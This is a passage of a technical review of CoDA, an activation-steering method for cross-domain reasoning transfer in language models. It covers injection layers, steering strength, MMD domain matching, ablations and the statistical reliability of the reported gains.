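No form in the table uses more than one token's state at a time. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) instead trains low-rank changes to the attention matrices, so the shift at one token also depends on the tokens it attends to. The extra context may not matter much, because earlier layers have already mixed some of it into $h$. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of their network that exchanges information between tokens, the score fell only from 1.015 to 0.969.

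### From weight updates to shifts

Fine-tuning shifts hidden states by amounts that depend on the input. For example, if fine-tuning changes a layer's multiplier from 2 to 2.5, the output rises from 2 to 2.5 for an input of 1, and from 6 to 7.5 for an input of 3. Adding a fixed vector can't produce both shifts, but adding $0.25h$ can, where $h$ is the layer's output before fine-tuning.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work this out for real networks. They scale a LoRA update by a strength $s$ and expand the hidden state $h'$ of the updated model around $s = 0$:

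$$h'(x, s) = h(x) + s\,g(x) + r(s), \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the direction in which the update starts to push the state for input $x$, and the remainder $r(s)$ has a bound that grows with $s^2$. To get a single steering vector for all inputs, they average $g(x)$ over a sample of inputs, because the average minimises the squared error. Averaging discards the variation of $g$ between inputs. Their bound on the resulting error depends on how far apart the inputs are and how quickly $g$ changes between them.

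With squared error, the best fixed vector is the average shift over all inputs, while the best adapter gives the average shift over inputs with the same $h$. The best adapter therefore always does at least as well as the best fixed vector on the training distribution, and how much better it does depends on how much of the variation in the shift $h$ can predict. For CoDA, this difference would be easy to measure by fitting both to the source data and comparing their errors on held-out questions.

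Changing weights and changing activations are not always equivalent. A block computes $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is its input and $F$ its feed-forward part. Adila and colleagues show that fine-tuning the output weights of $F$ can rescale $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged, while a linear correction after the block acts on the sum. If $x$ and $F(x)$ point the same way, steering can turn $x + F(x)$ into $2x + 2F(x)$ but not into $x + 2F(x)$. Training both kinds of change together outperformed training either one alone by up to 3.8%.

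### Middle layers or the first layers

Yan and colleagues tried different injection layers in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B. In the 27B model, accuracy peaked at 90.0% at layer 34 and was lower at layer 24 and from layer 50 onwards. The 90.0% is presumably for transfer from ProofWriter to LogicalDeduction, since no other pairing in the sweep comes close. The main results give 91.6% for the same pairing, a difference of about five questions out of 300. A gap of a point or two between neighbouring layers is therefore little evidence that one layer is better than the other.

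The chosen layer is exactly halfway up in five of the eight models and within three layers of halfway in the other three. This choice seems to come from a rule of thumb rather than a separate search for each model. A rule of thumb would limit how much the choice depends on target answers.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite for learned CoT Vectors, which worked best in the first few layers, often the very first. They used a higher learning rate for the first four layers of Qwen, but that can't fully explain the result, because they used a single rate throughout Llama and still saw an early peak. The gains on Llama were small, though, so the position of that peak is uncertain. The shallowest layer that Yan and colleagues name is 24, more than a third of the way through the model, so they may not have tested the early layers, and their results don't rule out a second peak there.

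A more convincing explanation is that the two methods apply their losses in different places. Wu and colleagues add the vector at one layer but compare student and teacher at the final hidden states of the answer tokens, so a vector in the first layer can use the whole network to produce the desired effect. CoDA compares states at the injection layer itself. In the first layer, the teacher state for the last token of a solution contains little beyond the token itself and slight information about nearby text, so the adapter has hardly any reasoning to copy. At later layers the adapter has more to copy, but fewer layers remain to use it, so one would expect a peak at an intermediate layer.

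Some evidence from other models fits this account. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from hidden states across a written chain of thought. The probes worked in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. If Gemma is similar, the teacher's hidden states start to encode the answer somewhere between a quarter and halfway up its layers. A direct test would be to train CoDA's adapter in an early layer but apply the source loss near the top. If the best layer for the adapter moved down, the position of the loss would be the cause.

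The adapter's flexibility may also help, since middle-layer states vary and a correction that depends on the state should work better across them. Flexibility can't be the only factor, because even learned fixed vectors did no harm in the middle layers.

The disagreement also affects CoDA's comparison with the closest competing method, learned CoT Vectors. Yan and colleagues ran these vectors in the same middle-to-late layers as CoDA, whereas Wu and colleagues recommend the first layer and warn that learned vectors in middle and deep layers easily overfit. A fair comparison would run each method in its own best layer. Other kinds of steering have no universal best layer either. Jin and colleagues' network scored 1.044 in layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.946 in layer 15 and 1.015 in layer 20.

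### Steering strength

CoDA's default strength $\alpha$ is 1.5. Yan and colleagues swept $\alpha$ on the Gemma models and report that values from 1.0 to 2.5 help consistently, while values below 0.5 have too little effect. $\alpha$ is an input to the algorithm but appears in none of the equations, which all add the adapter's output unscaled. The paper describes $\alpha$ as the intensity of the signal "during inference", which suggests that the adapter is trained at a strength of 1 and scaled afterwards.

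If so, the useful range is surprising. Let $\Delta = m(h) - h$ be the ideal correction. An adapter that has learned it exactly and runs at strength $\alpha$ leaves an expected squared distance to the teacher state of

$$(1-\alpha)^2 \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \text{a constant}$$

The distance is smallest at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$ it is as large as with no correction, and at 2.5 the first term is 2.25 times its uncorrected size. A model steered at 2.5 would be further from the teacher state than an unsteered one, yet Yan and colleagues report an improvement.

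One possible explanation is that the adapter learns too small a correction. It starts at zero, the second loss pulls it elsewhere, and training may stop early. If it has learned at most 80% of the ideal correction, a strength of 2.5 takes the state no further from the teacher state than it was at the start. Alternatively, accuracy may not depend on resembling the teacher state, and the adapter may simply have found a useful direction. Measuring the distance to the teacher state at each strength, on held-out source questions, would help decide between these explanations.

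If the strength $\alpha$ is also applied during training, the adapter can cancel it by learning a correction $1/\alpha$ times as large. The strength would then mainly affect how fast the adapter learns, which would make a pronounced peak in accuracy hard to explain.

How much steering strength matters depends on which layers are steered. Wu and colleagues added an extracted CoT Vector to layer 6 of Qwen and got 78.0% to 78.4% on GSM8K at every strength from 0.8 to 1.5. On MATH-Hard, adding one to layer 17 lowered accuracy at every strength they tried. Adding extracted vectors to all 28 layers gave 76.7% at a strength of 0.2, 67.1% at 0.3 and 14.5% at 0.5. Accuracy with learned vectors fell as they were added to more layers, from 83.5% with the first layer alone to 76.1% with the first three.

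Bao, Li and colleagues (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, 2026) argue against choosing the strength after training, because the usual search generates hundreds of steered responses for each vector and the best value differs between vectors. They train strength and direction together, and scale the two learning rates in opposite ways as the model gets wider so that neither dominates the updates. Jin and colleagues vary the strength at random during training, which keeps their method stable over an eightfold range. With either approach, CoDA would not need a search that uses target answers.

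### Which tokens the adapter changes

The more serious omission is that Yan and colleagues don't specify which tokens supply the teacher state, or which tokens the adapter corrects when the model answers a new question. Taken literally, the inference equations mean that the adapter corrects the question's states once and passes them on. An implementation that runs the adapter on every forward pass would also correct the state of each token the model writes.

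Bao and colleagues report that vectors which change only a few prompt tokens can beat those that change every token on AxBench, and that constant intervention can damage text quality. But changing only the prompt has a weakness in long answers. LoReFT, which does this, averaged 80.2% with LLaMA-7B on eight commonsense benchmarks where the model answers directly, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, LoReFT scored 26.0% and LoRA 37.5%. *ReFT* suggests that the effect of the intervention fades as the output gets longer, though GSM8K is also harder.

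Correcting every token would avoid the fading but take CoDA's adapter outside its training data. The adapter is trained on states from a model that has processed only the question. Halfway through an answer, the model has also processed half of its own solution, and part of the gap the adapter learned to close is already gone. Adding the full correction at each new token could therefore push the state well past the teacher's, and a strength of 1.5 would increase the overshoot.

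## Matching labelled and unlabelled questions

The adapter learns from the source loss what to add to the states of source questions, but this loss does not determine what the adapter does to target questions, whose states may be unlike any in the source data. CoDA's other loss is the only part of training that involves target questions. At each step, Yan and colleagues apply the adapter to a batch of states from each domain and measure how much the two sets of corrected states differ.

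The source loss brings corrected source states close to teacher states, and the matching loss makes corrected target states, as a group, resemble corrected source states. The corrected state for a target question should then be roughly the state a worked solution would have produced, although nobody has written one. Yan and colleagues have to compare groups because target questions are not paired with individual source questions.

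### Maximum mean discrepancy

Their measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Take any function of a hidden state, average it over each sample and subtract. If the distributions are the same, the difference is zero apart from sampling noise. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a certain class of smooth functions can produce. For a suitable class, this maximum has a closed form that needs only a kernel $k$, a measure of similarity between two vectors. With $N$ corrected source states $s_i$ and $M$ corrected target states $t_j$, CoDA uses

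$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(s_i, s_{i'}) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(t_j, t_{j'}) - \frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j)$$

The within-source term is the average similarity over all pairs of source states, including each state paired with itself. The within-target term is the same average for target states, and the cross term is twice the average similarity between a source state and a target state. When the domains match, source states are about as similar to target states as they are to each other, so the cross term cancels the other two.

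The usual choice is a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Simpler kernels miss some differences. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, can't separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails.

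Suppose each state is a single number, the source states are 0 and 1, the target states are 2 and 3, and the width is 1. Two equal states have similarity 1 and two states one apart have similarity 0.607, so the within-source term is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.803. The within-target term is the same. The four similarities between domains are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.16. If the adapter moves both target states down by 2, they become 0 and 1, the average similarity between domains rises to 0.803, and the squared MMD falls to 0.

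The adapter could instead send 2 to 1 and 3 to 0. The target states would again occupy 0 and 1, so the squared MMD would again be 0. But if 0 and 2 belong to questions with the answer "true", and 1 and 3 to questions with the answer "false", each target state would now sit on a source state with the opposite answer. The matching loss is the same for this pairing as for the correct one. The source loss doesn't help directly either, because it involves no target states. The adapter's starting point and limited flexibility favour one pairing over another, which may be enough in practice but doesn't guarantee the correct pairing.

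Using the same adapter for both domains doesn't rule out a bad pairing. If the two domains' states start far apart, the adapter can distinguish them and correct each domain differently.

### Spreading, clustering and the width of the kernel

Minimising the within-source and within-target terms pushes the states of each domain apart, because both terms have a plus sign and similarity rises as states move closer. For example, moving the source states from 0 and 1 to 0 and 3 lowers the within-source term from 0.803 to 0.506. Yan and colleagues write that these terms "encourage intra-domain clustering", which is the reverse of their effect. The cross term pulls source and target states towards each other.

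In *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain how this spreading can make classes overlap. They study a linear version, in which the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means, and show that it equals, up to a constant factor, the total spread of the data minus the spread within each domain. In the example above, the means are 0.5 and 2.5, so the squared distance is 4. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 1.5 add up to 5, those from each domain's own mean add up to 1, and 5 − 1 = 4. When a method holds the total spread fixed and matches the domains class by class, it has to widen each class, and neighbouring classes start to overlap. The states would then match well between domains, but different answers would be harder to tell apart. CoDA does not fix the total spread, and its source loss holds the source states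 in place, so any blurring would mainly affect the target states.

Small batches do create a weak pull towards clustering. Suppose the two domains already have identical distributions, and let $\kappa$ be the average similarity between two different states. With $m$ states from each domain, the expected value of the squared MMD is still

$$\frac{2}{m}(1-\kappa)$$

For CoDA's batches of 32, this bias can be as much as 0.0625. The adapter can reduce it by making all the states more similar, which raises $\kappa$ without improving the match. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate, which removes this incentive by leaving out each state's similarity to itself.

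The width of the kernel matters more, and Yan and colleagues give neither the kernel nor its width. Gretton and colleagues warn that MMD loses its ability to detect differences when the width is far too small or far too large, and use the median distance between points as a compromise. If two hidden states in Gemma-3-27B differ by only 0.1 in each of their 5,376 numbers, their squared distance is about 54, and their similarity at a width of 1 is about two in a trillion. Nearly every pair of different states would have a similarity of almost zero, and the gradient would be almost zero too. The width that works in the one-dimensional example would therefore have no effect in CoDA, which presumably uses a much larger one.

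The two losses have equal weight, but they may differ greatly in scale, so it is also unclear how strongly the matching loss acts. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD can't exceed 2. The source loss, as Yan and colleagues write it, sums squared differences over all 5,376 coordinates, so a gap of 0.1 in each gives about 54. If their code averages over the coordinates instead, as the name "mean squared error" suggests, the same gap gives 0.01. The matching loss could be negligible in the first case and dominant in the second. Yan and colleagues do report that accuracy first rises and then falls as they increase the weight of the matching loss.

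### When matching helps

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard account of why matching might work. They consider questions with two possible answers and a classifier $h$ from some set of classifiers $H$. With enough unlabelled questions from both domains, its error on the target satisfies, approximately,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

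Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source. The divergence $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the pair disagrees on source questions and how often it disagrees on target questions. The term $\lambda^*$ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves on both domains. It quantifies the assumption that the two domains share a way of getting from question to answer.

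Source answers are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabelled questions are enough to estimate the divergence, but estimating $\lambda^*$ requires target answers. A matching method reduces the divergence and relies on $\lambda^*$ staying small, but the adapter can change $\lambda^*$ too, because it changes the states the classifier uses. In the example with two source and two target states, a rule that answers "true" at 0 and 2 and "false" at 1 and 3 makes no mistakes, so $\lambda^*$ is 0 if $H$ contains that rule. After the adapter has swapped the target states, the divergence is 0, but $\lambda^*$ has risen to 1 because every rule that is right about a source state is wrong about the target state in the same place.

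In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which the simplest way of matching has this effect. The source covers the interval from −1 to 0, with the answer "false" in the lower half and "true" in the upper half. The target covers the interval from 1 to 2, with "true" in the lower half and "false" in the upper half. Answering "true" only between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for both domains. But if each domain is shifted by 1 onto the interval from 0 to 1, the distributions match perfectly and the answers are opposite everywhere. The adapter would have had to flip one of the domains to make the answers match, so a preference for simple shifts does not prevent this error in general.

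Matching helps when the same rule connects corrected states to answers in both domains. Zhao and colleagues prove a second upper bound on target error, whose last term measures how much the two domains' rules differ. If the rules agree, low source error and a close match are enough for low target error.

There is a separate problem when some answers are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half the source answers are "true", but 90% of the target answers are. If the corrected states match perfectly and the answer depends only on them, the model must answer "true" equally often in both domains. A model that makes no mistakes on the source will then answer "true" to half the target questions and get at least 40% of them wrong. Zhao and colleagues derive a general lower bound for two-answer questions:

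$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

The bound holds whenever the answers differ between the domains at least as much as the states do. $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the distributions of correct answers, $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are those of the corrected states, and $d_{JS}$ is a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. For the example, the bound guarantees a combined error of at least about 7%, much less than the 40% that simple counting gives, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always tight. The bound matters because it shows that when the answer distributions differ, a better match forces a higher minimum error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match representations while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

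Zhao and colleagues also observed something like this when matching pairs of digit datasets in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while training accuracy on the source kept improving. Their method trains a second network to tell the domains apart instead of computing MMD, but the same argument applies. If CoDA's target accuracy also peaked early in training, the source loss wouldn't show it.

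### From verdicts to multiple choice

One of CoDA's pairings goes from FOLIO, which has three possible verdicts, to LogicalDeduction, which is normally a multiple-choice test. Taken literally, the theory rules out success on this pairing, because no answer is correct in both domains. If the states matched perfectly, they would carry no information about whether a question called for a verdict or an option. If the answer also depended only on those states, the two error rates would add up to at least 100%.

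Yan and colleagues report 88.3% on this pairing for Qwen2.5-32B, so the literal reading can't be right. One reason is that a transformer's answer depends on more than one state. If the adapter matches only the last token's state, the upper layers can still attend to the rest of the question, including its list of options. Yan and colleagues' measurements also show that the match is far from perfect. So if CoDA works, it works partly because it doesn't fully minimize its matching loss.

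A more charitable way to apply the theory is to treat the method of solution, rather than the answer, as the label. FOLIO and LogicalDeduction both require combining premises and excluding possibilities, and the answer format matters less. But the mix of methods then has to be similar in both domains, which is doubtful for GSM8K and LogicalDeduction. Matching these two pulls the model's states on ordering puzzles towards its states after reading arithmetic. Nobody has measured which methods these states encode, so it is unclear from the theory whether matching should help in CoDA.

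### What each loss contributes

Yan and colleagues removed each loss in turn from four models. The table gives average accuracy over the eight source-target pairings, next to the unmodified model's accuracy.

| Model (% correct) | Both losses | Source loss only | Matching loss only | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.0 | 73.4 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.7 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
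| Gemma-3-12B | 81.3 | 77.9 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.0 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 77.2 |

They conclude that both losses are necessary for stable performance. Their ablation table omits the zero-shot scores, and comparing against those makes the result more surprising. On Qwen2.5-32B, the source loss alone gains only 0.4 points over zero-shot, the matching loss alone loses 1.9, and the two together gain 4.0. Imitating the teacher state, which is the part of CoDA meant to teach reasoning, appears to do almost nothing for this model unless the adapter also matches the domains. This would make sense if an adapter trained only on source states added more or less arbitrary corrections to target states.

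In Gemma-3-27B, the source loss alone accounts for more than half of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because the reported zero-shot average is 77.2%, but the eight scores behind it average 76.0%. The source loss alone adds between 4 and 6 points, and the full method adds between 8 and 9. Even the matching loss alone adds 1 to 3 points, which is odd because training without the source loss uses no worked solutions.

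That gain comes entirely from LogicalDeduction, where the matching loss alone raises Gemma-3-27B from 77.7% to an average of 83.6%. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, the average falls by 0.9 points. Gemma's score on LogicalDeduction seems easy to raise, since examples retrieved by simple keyword search lift it to about 85%. The unmodified model may lose points there for a superficial reason that almost any intervention corrects, such as the format of its answers.

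There is good reason to doubt the ablation's numbers. Removing the matching loss lowers the scores of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B by exactly the same number of points in each of the eight pairings: 3.5, 3.4, 3.2, 3.6, 3.4, 3.3, 4.0 and 4.1. Removing the source loss also lowers their scores by identical amounts. The same is true of the two Gemma models, which makes 32 exact matches. Models of different sizes, answering hundreds of questions in separate runs, can't plausibly agree this closely. Some of the scores are also impossible for a single run. On LogicalDeduction's 300 test questions, 253 correct answers give 84.3% and 254 give 84.7%, but the table lists 84.5%. Averaging over several runs could produce such a score, but Yan and colleagues mention no repeated runs. Until someone repeats the ablation, it is weak evidence that either loss helps.

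The matching loss might work by preventing the adapter from memorising the source data, as other kinds of regularisation do, rather than by bringing the domains together. Even a sound ablation wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. A useful control would replace the target questions in training with questions from an unrelated dataset. If accuracy on the target questions rose just as much, matching the domains would not explain the improvement.

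Other studies of MMD in large pretrained models have had mixed results. In the study closest in design, *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on text embeddings from frozen models to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The labelled examples were product and restaurant reviews. On film reviews, a similar domain, adding MMD or other matching losses made practically no difference. On financial news, a more distant domain, adding MMD raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.309 to 0.442 with the smallest Qwen3 model and from 0.632 to 0.728 with the middle one, but lowered it from 0.421 to 0.331 with the largest. The financial test had only 93 sentences, so the pattern may be noise. The kernel width of 1 may also have been too narrow for MMD to have much effect on vectors of 1,024 numbers.

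In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) took driving models that plan a route from images and text and adapted them to cities they hadn't been trained on. Applying MMD uniformly, as the only adaptation, failed badly in all six combinations of model and dataset. Their method applies MMD only to the layers where image information causes most of the gap between cities, trains LoRA updates in others and leaves the rest frozen. It had the smallest gap of the adaptation methods in all six combinations. This agrees with CoDA's Qwen results, where matching alone did worse than no adaptation, and suggests that results depend heavily on where in the model the domains are matched.

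### Measuring the match

To check that CoDA brings the domains together, Yan and colleagues projected the hidden states onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. They then computed three scores from the plots.

| States | Neighbour mixing | Silhouette score | MMD in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.12% | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| CAA | 9.08% | 0.11 | 0.039 |
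| Learned CoT Vectors | 0.00% | 0.65 | 0.036 |
| CoDA | 12.92% | 0.03 | 0.035 |

CAA (contrastive activation addition) is the untrained difference vector. The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to points in its own domain with its average distance to points in the other. It is near 1 for well-separated domains and near 0 for overlapping ones. Neighbour mixing is presumably the share of a point's ten nearest neighbours that come from the other domain.

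On this measure, CoDA brings the domains closer together but leaves them mostly separate. Yan and colleagues describe the result as "robust manifold fusion", but on average 12.92% of a point's neighbours come from the other domain. If two sets of equal size were fully mixed, about half would. The share would be lower for sets of unequal size, and Yan and colleagues don't give the sizes. Even for CommonsenseQA and LogicalDeduction, whose training sets are the most unequal of any pairing, full mixing would give about 20%.

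The plots are a poor basis for any of these scores. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve distances, and the gaps between clusters can depend on its settings as much as on the data. The silhouette score and MMD are both computed from distances, so they partly measure how t-SNE arranged the points.

Adding the same fixed vector to every state in both domains leaves all distances between states unchanged, so silhouette score, neighbour mixing and MMD with a Gaussian kernel would not change in the original space. Yet CAA appears to raise mixing from 0.12% to 9.08%, and learned CoT Vectors reduce MMD almost as much as CoDA does. Either t-SNE produced these changes, or Yan and colleagues added the vectors only to target states or measured at a later layer. In the last two cases, the comparison with CoDA may not be like for like.

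Better mixing does not go along with better accuracy among the baselines either. Learned CoT Vectors show no mixing, but their average accuracy is higher than CAA's on all eight language models.

A better check would use the full hidden states of questions held out from training. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, with more mistakes indicating a closer match. But such a classifier may pick up differences that don't affect the output. In Cui and colleagues' driving models, a classifier identified the city with over 95% accuracy at every layer, so the researchers replaced the states from one city with those from a similar scene in another and measured how far the planned route moved. A similar test for CoDA would swap states between source and target questions, with and without the adapter, and record whether the model's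 reasoning changes.

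## Measured transfer between reasoning tasks

CoDA's main experiment measures accuracy on target questions for eight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 3, and Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and colleagues tested each model on eight source-target pairings. Six pairings connect ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction with each other in both directions. The other two go from GSM8K and from CommonsenseQA to LogicalDeduction. LogicalDeduction is therefore the target in half of the pairings and has half the weight in every average.

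The baselines for CoDA are the unmodified model and eight other methods. Four are retrieval methods that add solved examples from the source domain to the prompt. BM25 selects examples that share words with the target question, Embedding selects those with similar meaning, ConE selects those that make the question easiest for the model to predict, and DIN compares hidden states. LoRA and P-tuning train on the source solutions, but P-tuning learns input vectors without changing the model's weights. CAA and learned CoT Vectors add a fixed vector to the model's activations.

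| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.9 | 64.0 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 64.2 |
| BM25 | 51.5 | 63.9 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 51.7 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 64.0 |
| Embedding | 51.8 | 64.6 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 64.7 |
| ConE | 53.2 | 66.0 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 66.0 |
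| DIN | 55.9 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 66.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRA | 45.2 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 64.9 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| P-tuning | 47.2 | 58.6 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| CAA | 52.5 | 65.3 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 65.7 |
| Learned CoT Vectors | 53.6 | 66.4 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 65.1 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| CoDA | 58.0 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 67.9 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 69.1 |

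CoDA has the highest average for every model, 4.0 to 8.1 points above zero-shot but only 0.6 to 2.1 points above the next-best method. Another method beats it in 11 of the 64 individual pairings and ties with it in three. From FOLIO to LogicalDeduction on Gemma-3-27B, for example, learned CoT Vectors score 91.4% and CoDA 87.0%.

### How DIN chooses its examples

DIN, short for domain-invariant neurons, is the strongest competing method for six of the eight models. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the hidden state. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, introduced DIN in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, also in April 2026. The method aims to find source examples that share a target question's logical structure, whatever their subject.

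For each question, DIN averages the hidden states over all tokens at a given layer. It then compares each neuron's average in the source domain, $m_k^S$, and in the target domain, $m_k^T$, with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over both domains together:

$$z_k^S = \frac{m_k^S - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad z_k^T = \frac{m_k^T - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A neuron counts as domain-invariant if both scores are above a threshold $\tau$ or both below $-\tau$. DIN joins the chosen neurons from several layers into one vector per question and finds source questions whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the target question's. A penalty on examples that resemble each other keeps the selection varied. The prompt contains two source problems with their solutions, followed by the target question.

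The selection rule can't work as written. If a neuron averages 4 on source questions and 2 on target questions, the joint mean lies between the two, so one score is positive and the other negative. The same is true of any neuron whose two averages differ, and if they are equal, both scores are zero. With a threshold of zero or more, the rule therefore selects no neurons. The public code presumably does something different.

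In the DIN paper, Yan and colleagues support the idea by removing the selected neurons from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing neurons in the layer six from the end raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8.0%, compared with 0.07% for random neurons. This suggests the selected neurons matter for predicting text, but not that they represent a form of reasoning common to both domains. A more relevant test replaced the selected neurons with random ones when retrieving GSM8K examples for FOLIO questions. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points across four models, so using the selected neurons seems to help a little.

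The DIN paper's individual scores imply an average gain over zero-shot of 0.4 to 1.7 points for each of nine models across four pairings. The paper also compares DIN with X-ICL, which adds explanations to the examples, and Set-BSR, which picks examples that jointly cover the question's wording. All 36 scores for X-ICL are identical to those for Set-BSR, so at least one method's scores must be wrong.

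### Simple retrieval with a better number of examples

*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the three simpler retrieval methods on many of the same models and datasets as CoDA. Most of its team also worked on CoDA. Its best results for Gemma-3-27B are considerably better than those in CoDA's table. On the seven pairings the two studies share, ConE averages 83.3% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 81.7% in CoDA's. CoDA averages 84.2% on those pairings, so its lead over ConE shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.9 when Liu and colleagues' figure is used.

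The comparison somewhat favours ConE because CoDA's baselines use four examples, whereas Liu and colleagues' main table appears to report the best test score from one to four examples. Someone without target answers couldn't choose the number of examples this way. But Yan and colleagues also looked at target accuracy when they explored CoDA's layer and strength, so a fair comparison would tune both methods or neither.

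Liu and colleagues found no overall difference between the two simplest methods, with word matching averaging 66.7% over all models and pairings and embeddings 66.6%. They explain the benefit of retrieval as "reasoning structure repair", in which an example with the right structure restores a step the model had missed. Their evidence comes from questions that Gemma-3-27B got wrong without examples and right with them. This selection leaves out questions that went from right to wrong, and it can't show that an example with a different structure would have failed.

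### Sampling error

At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error of a single score is 3.0 percentage points on FOLIO's 204 questions, 2.5 on LogicalDeduction's 300 and 1.8 on ProofWriter's 600. The error is smaller when two methods answer the same questions. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the test, as in the earlier example with CoT Vectors, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}}$$

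which is 2.2 points for FOLIO, 1.8 for LogicalDeduction and 1.3 for ProofWriter. A difference has to be about twice as large to be convincing: 4.3, 3.6 and 2.5 points respectively. Only three of CoDA's 64 differences from DIN reach that size in its favour, all of them with the smallest Qwen model.

Averaging over eight pairings reduces the standard error, but by less than eight separate test sets would, because four pairings reuse the same 300 questions. The standard error of the average difference would be 0.6 points if the methods disagreed on unrelated questions in each pairing and 1.1 points if they disagreed on the same questions every time, so the true value is probably in between. It would be larger if the methods disagreed on far more than 10% of questions, which may happen with two methods as different as an adapter and a longer prompt.

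By this standard, sampling error can't account for CoDA's gains over the unmodified model, since even the smallest gain is 4.0 points. For most individual models, its lead over the best rival could be due to chance. CoDA leads on all eight models, but they answered the same questions, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### Which targets improve

The table below gives CoDA's gain over zero-shot, averaged over the pairings that end in each target.

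| Gain (points) | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction | 12.9 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| FOLIO | 1.1 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| ProofWriter | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | −5.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

LogicalDeduction improves by 9.0 points on average, FOLIO by 4.5 and ProofWriter by 2.9. The overall gain is 6.4 points, but it would be 5.5 if each target had equal weight.

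The choice of source dataset seems to make little difference. LogicalDeduction gains 9.8 points when the source is ProofWriter, 9.5 with GSM8K, 8.6 with CommonsenseQA and 8.3 with FOLIO. If CoDA transferred a way of reasoning, a logic dataset like FOLIO should help with logic more than the everyday multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA do, especially since writing out steps barely helps with such questions. The similar gains fit better with a general effect that almost any source can produce, such as correcting the answer format.

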